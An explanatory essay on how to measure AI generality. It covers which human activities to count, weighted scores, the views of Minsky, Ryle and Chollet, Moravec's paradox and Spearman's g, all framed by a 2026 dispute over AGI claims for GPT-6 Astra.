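# Which Human Activities Count When Measuring the Generality of AI

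## What must be decided before an AI can be said to match people in general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across most or all tasks of some chosen kind. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, which can do only a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. Definitions differ on which kinds of task matter and how well the system has to do them. People work, but they also cook, look after children, play games, tell jokes and watch films, so anyone comparing a machine with people "in general" has to choose which of these activities to include and how much each one matters.

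A dispute in September 2026 showed what happens when nobody makes that choice. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. That Sunday Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His post did little more than mention the Nvidia hardware behind the model and congratulate the OpenAI team (*Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, The Tribune). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026) and complained of "no evidence and no definitions" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares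 'AGI has arrived'*, Business Today, 2026). A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes this definition in covering the launch, and notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. A looser definition is also in use, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives as systems that are generally smarter than humans. It mentions no activities. Brockman did not judge Astra by either definition. In Stratechery's *An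 Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Huang had answered a much more specific question six months earlier. The podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang replied "I think we've achieved AGI", as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Few AI researchers would accept that test, since it counts only one activity, but an outsider could check whether such a business exists. The September claims, whether right or wrong, give an outsider nothing comparable to check.

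### Activities, tasks and generality

An activity is something people do in ordinary life, such as cooking, filing taxes or playing chess. A task is a bounded piece of an activity with a result that someone can score. For example, keeping a household's tax affairs in order for twenty years is an activity that includes many tasks, such as filling in one tax form from one wage statement, and much that is hard to score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark therefore directly measures only performance on tasks. Concluding from that performance that a system can do taxes is an inference, which is sometimes safe.

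Generality is the breadth of the range of tasks a system can do well, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, considered that generality enough for AGI. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Todd, writing before Astra's release, called later, stronger models impressively general but not yet AGI, because they were still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks. Both sides accept that the models are general, but they disagree about whether that is enough for AGI or whether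 a system must also reach a human level across the full range of cognitive tasks.

Some people also doubt that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing, natural or artificial, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. If she is right, one can still count how many kinds of task a system does well, but the count would not measure a single inner capacity.

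### A score, and what it leaves open

Neither Brockman nor Huang offered a formula. The simplest way to turn a claim like theirs into a number is a weighted average:

G = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

G is the generality score for a list of activities numbered 1 to n. For each activity, p is the system's performance, where 0 means no success and 1 means it does as well as the people used as the standard. The weight w is how much that activity matters. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps G on the same scale from 0 to 1, and only the relative sizes of the weights affect the score.

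The scale for p has to stop at 1, or the score no longer measures generality. Without that limit, a calculator could score 1000 on arithmetic by doing it a thousand times as well as a person, and 0 on ninety-nine other activities. With equal weights, its G would be 1000/100, or 10, which would rate it ten times as general as a person.

The same system can get a different G depending on which activities are counted and how they are weighted. Suppose a system scores 0.9 at filing taxes, 0.8 at helping with homework and 0.1 at cooking. With equal weights, G is 1.8/3, or 0.6. Without cooking, G rises to 0.85. If cooking is included and the three activities are weighted by the hours a household might spend on them, say 1 for taxes, 3 for homework and 6 for cooking, G falls to 0.39.

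The inclusion rule, which determines which activities enter the comparison, has the most visible effect, since any activity left out effectively has a weight of zero. OpenAI's Charter includes economically valuable work, while Fridman included one business. Any such list also depends on when it is written, and a machine would be tested on quite different activities under a list from 1700 than under one from today. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and the basics of programming, which people a few hundred years ago could not have done, and most of them no longer learn to grow food. The researcher Gary Lupyan, in the same Scientific American article, takes this as a shift in what people bother to learn, not as a sign that children have become more intelligent.

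For each activity on the list, someone must also decide which parts to test. Cooking includes deciding what to make from what is in the fridge, following a recipe, chopping, tasting, and noticing that the onions are about to burn. A written test can cover only the first two. Fried mentions that OpenAI showed Astra filling out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer states an employee's wages. That may be most of the work of filing taxes for someone with one job and no other income, but it is the easy part for a freelancer who also has to sort through receipts.

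Activities could be weighted by hours, money or difficulty. Even giving every item the same weight requires a judgment, because the result then depends on how finely the list is divided. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on household paperwork and 0.1 on cooking. As two items, they average 0.5. If paperwork is split into taxes, insurance claims and school forms, each still at 0.9, the average rises to 0.7 under the same equal weighting.

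We must also decide which human reference group's performance counts as 1. It might be the median adult, the trained professional, or the best in the world. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, once spoke of a model that could take on anything people do and, in many fields, do it as well as a Nobel prizewinner. No human being meets that standard. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a bar that nearly all of them would fail measures something else. We can check any proposed score by working out G for an ordinary person. If accountants set the bar for taxes, chefs for cooking and teachers for homework, most adults will score well below 1, but I doubt anyone would conclude that they lack general intelligence. An employer considering replacing an accountant, however, has good reason to compare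 the machine with accountants. The two comparisons serve different purposes, and it is a mistake to read the result of one as an answer to the other.

Test conditions can change a score as much as ability does. Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, through two different harnesses (the software through which a model receives a test and acts in it). It scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other, which let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard compares this to a person remembering what they have just tried, which suggests that the higher score is the fair one, but the lower score comes from the setup that treats every company's model alike. Another decision is whether speed counts. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster, and an untimed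 test would not measure that difference. It must also be decided what counts as one system. OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem in mathematics within days of the AGI claims, but the AGI Society points out that a different internal model produced it and that Astra formalised and verified the result.

Finally, someone has to combine the scores, and an average is only one way to do it. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten quite different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. (Marcus's own count for Astra, according to Business Today, was one or two.) Suppose one system scores 1 on eight of ten activities and 0 on the other two, while another scores 0.8 on all ten. With equal weights, both have a G of 0.8. If success means a full 1, the first system passes the eight-of-ten rule and the second has no successes.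 A rule based on the worst score would rank the second system higher, at 0.8 against 0. Definitions of AGI also differ on this point. The Charter's definition requires "most" economically valuable work, whereas *What will remain for people to do* uses AGI for machines that perform "all" economically useful tasks more productively than people. A system that fell short on one task could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

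### One person's day

All of this requires a list of what people do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from about the beginning of 2025, complains that "no one in the AI community has bothered to characterize what people actually do". (Amodei's line about Nobel laureates comes from a footnote to the same essay.) The essay's examples of what AI systems of the time would struggle with include planning a weekend trip and arranging a child's summer, which means tracking camp dates, ages and other families' holidays while keeping up a conversation with everyone involved. Those doubts are now old, and OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra include booking a tennis court, though Fried cautions that it remains to be seen how well the model copes outside a demonstration. The complaint about the missing description does not depend on those doubts. It is aimed at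 AI researchers, and would be unfair to the statisticians who run time-use surveys, in which people record what they did through a whole day. The essay's own list of work, as it acknowledges, covers only paid jobs with no substantial physical component.

So take a woman who works in a payroll office and has a ten-year-old son, and follow her through a Tuesday.

Part of a payroll clerk's job is easy to score, because the payments are right or wrong and an AI could do the same month's payroll for comparison. But she also spends twenty minutes calming a colleague who thinks the company has underpaid him, and part of the afternoon showing a new hire which official procedures everyone ignores. Test-makers could score that work too, for example by asking the colleague and the new hire, or by checking what the new hire gets wrong the next month. This would take longer and the scores would be noisier,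 which is presumably why they prefer to score the payments.

An AI without a body can suggest a meal and talk someone through cooking it at home, and a panel could rate its advice. Evaluators must still decide whether giving that advice counts as cooking. They could instead give the AI a robot and rate the dinner, but a low score might then reflect the robot's clumsy hands more than the AI's poor judgement.

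When a mother helps her son with long division, she wants him to be able to do the next worksheet alone. If an AI helped him instead, the obvious score, marks on the current worksheet, would be the wrong one, because a system that supplied the right answers would get full marks without teaching him any division. A fair test would examine the boy some days later and, ideally, compare him with children whose parents had helped in the usual way.

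After he is in bed, she plays a video game for half an hour. This is the easiest part of her day to score, because the game already keeps score and does so the same way for a human player and a program. But she plays to unwind, and she can fully succeed at that even when she plays badly.

Then she watches a film. She produces nothing, so it is no longer clear what would count as a result. An AI could summarise the plot, guess the ending from the first half hour or explain why a line is funny, and people could mark its answers. These tasks are related to watching a film, and she did some of them without noticing, but she would probably deny that they were the point of watching it.

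She sleeps for eight hours, which gives a machine nothing to match. If activities are weighted by hours and sleep is counted with a performance of 0, a system that equalled her in every waking activity would have a G of only 16/24, about 0.67. Almost everyone would take sleep off the list, and most would say the reason is that sleeping takes no intelligence. If that is the rule, it also has to be applied to the film, and to the half hour she spent stirring a sauce while thinking about something else.

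## Do some activities require intelligence, or can any activity be done intelligently?

Anyone who takes sleep off the list because it needs no intelligence assumes that some activities need intelligence and others don't. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, assumed the same when he defined the field in 1968. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already rejected this division in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that intelligence lay in how people do things, and that they can do almost anything intelligently or stupidly. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), instead defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns an unfamiliar task. The disagreement affects testing, because following Minsky requires the right list of tasks, while following Chollet requires tasks that nobody has seen yet.

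### Chess and the AI effect

Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence "if done by humans", in the wording that Chollet quotes. This is a useful rule for deciding which activities to include because nobody has to define intelligence first. Most of us can already say roughly which tasks require intelligence in people. The rule includes payroll and long division but excludes sleep.

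The rule also rests on a sound inference. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would have let them learn many other things. We can therefore safely assume that a strong human player is intelligent.

The same inference can fail when we apply it to a machine. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluating positions, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a chess machine would need them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, by searching through sequences of moves. The program and the knowledge gained in building it carried over only to similar board games. People do use the abilities Newell listed when they play chess, Chollet writes, but a program can play without them.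 In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes it as a common fallacy about AI to assume that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's.

Once machines could play chess, people largely stopped treating it as a sign of machine intelligence. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a habit, now known as the AI effect, in which critics responded to each new thing a computer could do by saying that it wasn't thinking. She believed they kept changing the standard for intelligence. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence belonged to the engineers who wrote the program, and the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

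When critics decide that an activity a machine has mastered doesn't require intelligence, some have learned something from the result and others are moving the goalposts. A critic who has learned something from Deep Blue can state the lesson, for instance that search can master a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and must also downgrade similar games that no machine has won yet. A critic who strikes a task off the list only after a machine succeeds at it is moving the goalposts. Suppose a system scores 1 on nine activities out of ten and 0.2 on the tenth. With equal weights, its generality score G is 0.92. If the critic strikes off every activity the system has mastered, only the tenth remains and G is 0.2. Under that policy no system can score 1, because mastering the last activity would leave the list empty.

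Taken literally, Minsky's definition holds even after Deep Blue, since people still need intelligence to play chess. But on that reading, a machine's success at chess is no evidence that the machine is intelligent. This doesn't affect an employer who only wants to know which human tasks a machine can take over, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer from a list of successes that a machine is intelligent.

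### Why difficulty is a poor guide

To use Minsky's rule, someone also has to decide which tasks require intelligence in people, and most of us judge by difficulty. Tax law seems to take more intelligence than finding the milk in a crowded fridge.

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the order of difficulty was roughly reversed for machines. Computers could match adults at draughts or at the puzzles in intelligence tests, yet they could not see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Moravec explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting good at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing how much work they take. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

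Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make much the same point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They say that making out the objects in a cluttered room, which takes extremely complex processing, requires intelligence, as do grasping with five fingers, following speech and responding to someone's mood. Meanwhile, our working memory is tiny and our arithmetic is slow.

Two experiments that Chollet cites show that a task's difficulty depends little on the task itself. When people look for the shortest route through a small set of points on a flat surface, they quickly come close to the best answer because they can use their eyes. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms, which goes to the farthest remaining point each time. The two problems look almost identical when written down, but people find the first one easy because human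 brains evolved for navigation.

If an evaluator weighted activities by how hard people find them, the payroll clerk's calculations would count for far more than her noticing that a colleague was upset, and much of the credit would go to tasks computers could do decades ago. The paradox does not always hold. Speech recognition was once a central problem in AI and is now ordinary software, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel still list everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity among the things AI struggles with. Even if machines master these too, how hard a task feels to us is not a measure of how much intelligence it takes.

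### Doing something intelligently

Ryle was arguing against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first considering some rule or principle and then carrying it out. A chef, for example, would recite the recipe in his head and then cook. On this view the intelligence lies entirely in the thinking, so it would be natural to put theorising at the top of any list of activities and tumbling at the bottom.

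Ryle had two arguments against the view that acting intelligently requires considering a rule first. The first is that people do many things intelligently without being able to state the rules. A witty person can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but can't state rules for doing so, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. The second, his main objection, is that the view leads to a regress. Considering a rule can itself be done well or badly, since a person has to pick the relevant rule out of thousands and see how it fits the case. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of consideration before it, that one would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. So at some point a person must do something intelligently without considering a rule first, and Ryle saw no reason why that could not be the activity itself, such as cooking.

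A performance can be correct without being intelligent, as when a good clock keeps time or a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks perfectly. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," Ryle wrote. An intelligent performer is ready to notice and correct mistakes, build on successes and learn from other people's examples. Ryle's best-known example is the clown, who trips and tumbles much as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after a lot of rehearsal, at just the right moment, where the children can see him and without hurting himself. The audience admires the fall itself as an exercise of skill, and doesn't need to suppose that a second, hidden performance is going on in his head.

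If this is right, we can't include or exclude an activity just because of its kind. The woman stirring her sauce while thinking about something else may still be cooking intelligently if she turns the heat down as soon as she smells burning. Someone can watch a film attentively or miss half of it. Sleep is still one of the few activities we can exclude, since nobody can be careful or careless while asleep.

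How to score a manner of acting is less obvious. Ryle admits that a tactful act and a tactless one may look and sound exactly alike, and that a parrot might make the same remark as a wit. Testers can't tell the clown from the clumsy man by watching one fall. But Ryle took a skill to be a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and testers can investigate a disposition by changing the circumstances. If they move the children to the other side of the ring, the clown will fall over there, while the clumsy man will still fall wherever he happens to trip. If they put a bucket in the way, the clown may work it into the act.

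The same method would work for cooking. Suppose two kitchen robots each make nine good dinners out of ten from a standard set of ingredients. The testers then plant one fault in each of ten more dinners, such as a hob that runs too hot, a missing onion or a guest who mentions an allergy halfway through cooking. One robot still makes eight good dinners, and the other makes only one. The robots would get equal scores on an ordinary cooking test but very different scores for coping with faults. The testers could also repeat a fault a week later to see whether either robot had learned from it.

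The first objection to this test is that a developer who knows the list of faults can prepare a robot for every one of them. The robot would then only have been drilled in more responses, like a circus seal taught more tricks. Testers can prevent this by keeping the faults secret and continually changing them, which brings the test close to Chollet's. The second objection is that behaviour may never be enough to establish intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that readers commonly credit Ryle with behaviourism, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rejects purely behavioural criteria because they could never distinguish two systems that act alike but work by very different procedures. In practice, testers see only a small sample of what a system would do, so knowing its procedure can help them guess how it would handle the rest.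 They can use that knowledge without deciding whether two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation could still differ in intelligence.

Even if testers had a good way to score how intelligently an activity is done, they would still have to decide how much a clown's skill should count compared with an accountant's. Ryle's account doesn't help them decide, because he was explaining what we mean when we call an action intelligent and had no reason to rank activities.

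### Learning something new

According to Chollet, no fixed task shows that the system performing it is intelligent, because developers can give an unintelligent system the necessary skill in two ways. They can work out the solution themselves and write it into the code, as a programmer might for a type of IQ-test puzzle, or they can supply enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game but would learn almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

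So he proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out his averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of the system is the average of these contributions over all the tasks in some chosen range. Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to supply, given the simplest program that copes perfectly with the training examples. If that program also copes with the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task contributes nothing, however well the system does.

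Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, where skill and value both equal 1. Both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5/0.5, or 1. The second needs 0.9 and scores 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. The first therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task, even though both now perform it equally well. These numbers are invented. Real ones would have to be estimates, because the formula depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no general method can compute.

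Chollet built a test on these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC-AGI-3 is a later version. Each puzzle in the original shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is meant to have a different rule. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic notions that he thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared.

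An unfamiliar situation can involve a familiar task. One of Chollet's examples is a challenge from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot walks into a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. This tests how flexibly the robot can do one familiar activity, much as the planted faults did. Chollet places it below what he calls generality, the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience.

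This view is awkward when applied to people. A payroll clerk who has done the job well for thirty years would rate as less intelligent if she were slow to learn anything else, even though this doesn't matter to her employer. Chollet accepts that performance on a fixed task is the right measure when that task is all we want from a system. His own measure is meant to show how well the system would cope if the task changed.

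Measuring intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks also leaves open which tasks to choose. A learner that picks up an unfamiliar tax form at once may need months to learn to fold laundry, so its result depends on the mix of tasks. Chollet's formula gives each task a value, which he acknowledges is subjective. He also argues that no learner can be good at every conceivable problem, and compares general intelligence to physical fitness. We call someone who can run, swim and climb generally fit, even though she couldn't survive on Venus, because those are the activities we care about. For tests of human-like AI, he would give weight only to tasks that matter in human life. That excludes many strange puzzles but leaves cooking, payroll and telling jokes, and he doesn't say how much weight each should get.

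### Resemblance to people

Perhaps nobody can say what all intelligent activities have in common because they share no single feature. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1979 that "intelligent person" works like "chair". We have no definition that fits all chairs and nothing else, but we can judge how closely an object resembles a typical one. In the same way, Neisser thought, we call people intelligent when they are enough like an imagined typical intelligent person. That imagined person reasons well, learns fast, talks well, shows good sense and perhaps plays chess, but no one of these features is essential.

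His view allows a third interpretation of the AI effect. Good chess players used to have most of the other features too, because they were all people. Deep Blue played chess well but had almost none of the other features, so it never closely resembled an intelligent person. Those who refused to call it intelligent could have been applying the same standard as before.

This view is weak as a test because people imagine different typical cases. Chollet notes that cultures differ over which abilities make someone intelligent. He adds that people are reluctant to see intelligence in other species, and do so only when an animal does something they can relate to, such as using tools. They don't see an octopus's camouflage as intelligent, however complex it is. A very capable system could therefore score badly simply because it isn't much like us.

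Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose that we say openly when we are judging resemblance. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and ask evaluators to state who "us" is. They argue that AI is likely to be strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few people would make. They understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, but they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight those goals and environments. One model could rate a system's general intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give a very different number.

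On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, then, one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has it either. This seems right, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. A system that does better than another at every activity on the list scores higher overall however the activities are weighted. They also say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. Their argument matters when each side is better at some activities, as is usually the case when we compare today's AI with a person.

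### Measuring without the word "intelligence"

Evaluators could avoid the problems of measuring intelligence by measuring generality instead, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend in *On the Measure of a Model*. They separate three assumptions that are often made together: that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real inner capacity called intelligence explains success. They keep only the first. To show that it doesn't depend on the other two, they imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who trains only for handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo, while one who trains for the whole range avoids this failure without needing a theory of "athletic intelligence". Nobody built the robots, so the example shows that the assumptions can be separated, but not which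 engineer would do better in practice.

Their evidence is that models' scores on ARC correlate only weakly with people's preferences on LMArena, a site where users compare different models' answers, and that success on practical tasks is similarly uneven. Chollet himself wrote that a good benchmark should have a known statistical relationship with success at a range of real-world tasks. By that standard, a weak relationship counts against ARC, at least for the tasks they compared, even if ARC was meant to measure learning and not to predict which answers people like.

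Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which sets how likely each task is to come up. For a finite list of tasks, this is the weighted average G, with the probabilities in Q as the weights. A different Q can therefore change a system's score, just as weighting taxes, homework and cooking by hours did. Under this definition, the dispute about which activities count becomes a dispute about which Q to use.

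They also prove that testing on more tasks gives a more reliable result. When the tasks are independent draws from Q, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so a hundred tasks give about a tenth of the error of one. This helps evaluators estimate the average for a given Q, but not decide whether Q should contain mostly forms or mostly dinners.

An average can also hide where a system fails, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure of generality from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and others. They line tasks up by difficulty, plot how often the model succeeds at each level, calculate how widely its successes spread along that line, and divide 1 by the spread. This gives a higher score to a model that solves everything up to some level and nothing harder than to one whose successes are scattered. But a model that solves everything up to difficulty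 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.46, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.43, so the weaker model is rated eight times as general. The number makes sense only alongside a record of how hard the tasks were, and even then it measures how regular a system's abilities are more than how many things it can do. Moravec's paradox is also a problem for this measure, because Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, and a person and a calculator need vastly different resources to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

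Dropping the word "intelligent" has some benefit. Anyone who reports an average has to say which tasks it covers, whereas someone who says "intelligent" can leave the tasks unstated, as Brockman and Huang did when they spoke of AGI. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks. Since they care about how people use models, one natural reading is that the sample should represent what people ask models to do. That would be a reasonable Q for choosing an office assistant but a poor one for comparing a machine with people in general, because people mostly ask for things they think a model can do, and rarely for things like putting a child to bed.

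## Can psychological testing show which activities draw on intelligence?

If every mental task drew on the same ability, almost any varied list of tasks would measure it, and evaluators would have much less to argue about. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this pattern, known as the positive manifold, to a single general factor, g. If he was right, psychologists could also rank activities by how closely success at each correlates with g.

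### How to get g from a table of scores

Researchers begin by giving several tests to the same large group of people. For each pair of tests they calculate a correlation, which is 1 if people's scores on the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if knowing one score doesn't help to predict the other. Suppose four tests produce these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Arithmetic | Copying symbols |
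|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Number series | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Copying symbols | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so this is a positive manifold. The table is also orderly, because every test correlates most with vocabulary (or, for vocabulary itself, with number series) and least with copying symbols. Spearman explained such tables by splitting each score into a part that comes from g and a part specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the tests share only g, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings.

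That lets us work backwards from the table to find the loadings. If v, s and a are the loadings of vocabulary, number series and arithmetic, then v × s = 0.72, v × a = 0.63 and s × a = 0.56. So v² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, and v is 0.9. Dividing the rest of the vocabulary row by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for number series, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.5 for copying symbols.

We could also have found v using copying symbols instead of arithmetic, and 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 is again 0.81. This agreement is the evidence that one factor is enough. If being quick with figures helped people with both arithmetic and number series, the correlation between those two tests would be higher than the product of their loadings, and the two calculations would give different results. Real tables never fit perfectly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that most closely reproduce the table, and they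 add more factors if the remaining differences are too large.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with g, which here is 81 per cent for vocabulary and 25 per cent for copying symbols. The average over the four tests is 55 per cent. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation as possible. That sum also includes some variation specific to each test, so for the same table it accounts for about 65 per cent of the total. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

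Jensen (1984) describes a test's loading as the correlation it would have with a perfect test of g, one that measured nothing else. A high loading therefore means that the differences between people on a task follow g closely, which is not the same as the task needing a lot of intelligence. For example, nearly every adult can find the milk in a crowded fridge. Because adults barely differ at this task, its loading will be close to zero, even though Moravec counted seeing among the hardest things a brain does. Loadings identify the tasks that separate high scorers from low scorers, so they don't supply Minsky's list of tasks that require intelligence.

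Correlations between test scores also depend on who takes the tests. Spearman split his results into a group of normal ability and a group of low ability, and found a mean correlation of 0.47 in the first and 0.78 in the second. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reviews the long debate over why. One suggestion is that more able people find many of the items so easy that they can answer without much thought. In an experiment cited in the paper, the more able group got harder problems and the less able group got easier ones, and the more able group then showed the higher correlations.

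### Does it matter which tests we choose?

Spearman theorized that all mental tests share one factor. He concluded that testers could measure this factor with almost any of them, and that it mattered little whether a test used words, numbers or shapes. He called this the indifference of the indicator.

The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose we have a large stock of tests that each load 0.6 on g and share nothing else. Any two tests correlate at only 0.36, but the average of ten correlates at 0.92 with g, because averaging partly cancels what is specific to each test and keeps what they share. Two sets of ten with no test in common correlate at 0.85 with each other, and two such sets of fifty correlate at 0.97. Real tests behave much like this. Krakauer cites research in which independently built test batteries, designed to measure apparently different abilities, gave g factors that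 correlated above 0.95.

Activities that load weakly on g can still measure it well together if there are enough of them. If a hundred household chores each loaded only 0.2 on g, a person's score on any one chore would be almost useless for estimating their g, but their total over all hundred would correlate about 0.9 with it, provided that the chores had nothing else in common. A low loading is therefore a poor reason to exclude an activity, even for someone who only wants to measure g.

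But Spearman's principle applies to mental tests, and someone has to decide what counts as a mental test before calculating anything. *Science*, an old report in Time, describes how Spearman gave 94 tests to some 1,200 people and found the general factor in all the tests except those of physical strength and "fancifulness". Hernández-Orallo adds that the positive manifold keeps appearing as long as the tests aren't too closely tied to a particular culture or education. His examples of tests that are too closely tied are a chess test and a Korean vocabulary test. A psychologist who wants a clean measure of g has good reason to leave such tests out, but that reason doesn't justify an evaluator leaving playing chess and speaking Korean off a list of what people do.

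Spearman's critics also doubted that g is a single thing. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, used dice to imitate test scores and argued in 1916 that the correlations were equally consistent with there being a general ability and with there being none. A simplified version of his argument reproduces the table above. It assumes that the mind contains a hundred small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 81, number series 64, arithmetic 49 and copying symbols 25. On average, vocabulary and number series share about 52 abilities. Dividing 52 by 72, the square root of 81 × 64, gives a correlation of 0.72. The other five correlations also match the table, though nobody in this imaginary population has any general ability.

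Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, a regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Almost everyone accepts that psychometric g exists, but correlations between test scores can't establish that psychological g does.

### From tests to jobs

The sociologist Linda Gottfredson has done the most to apply g to life outside testing. In her 1997 paper *Why g Matters* and a later chapter in *g, Jobs, and Life* (Gottfredson, 2001), she argued that the advantage of a higher g grows with the complexity of the activity. The chapter treats life as a long battery of tests in which some activities load highly on g and others hardly at all.

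She begins by comparing the IQs of job applicants. The median was about 87 for applicants to factory packing jobs and about 120 for applicants to jobs as attorneys. She acknowledges that employers might simply like clever staff, so she then looks at what the work involves. Using data on most occupations in the United States around 1970, she ran a principal component analysis on 32 general features of jobs together with ratings of the aptitudes each job needs. The largest of the ten resulting factors was the overall complexity of the job. Compiling, combining and analysing information are among the features most closely tied to it, and planning, advising, persuading and instructing are also associated with it. Catering to people and entertaining them fall under a separate factor.

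Test scores also correlate with job performance. Gottfredson gives correlations from about 0.2 to 0.8 in civilian work, with an average near 0.5, and says that they rise as jobs become more complex. Salgado and Moscoso analysed 630 samples of workers and also found that job complexity changed how well general mental ability predicted performance.

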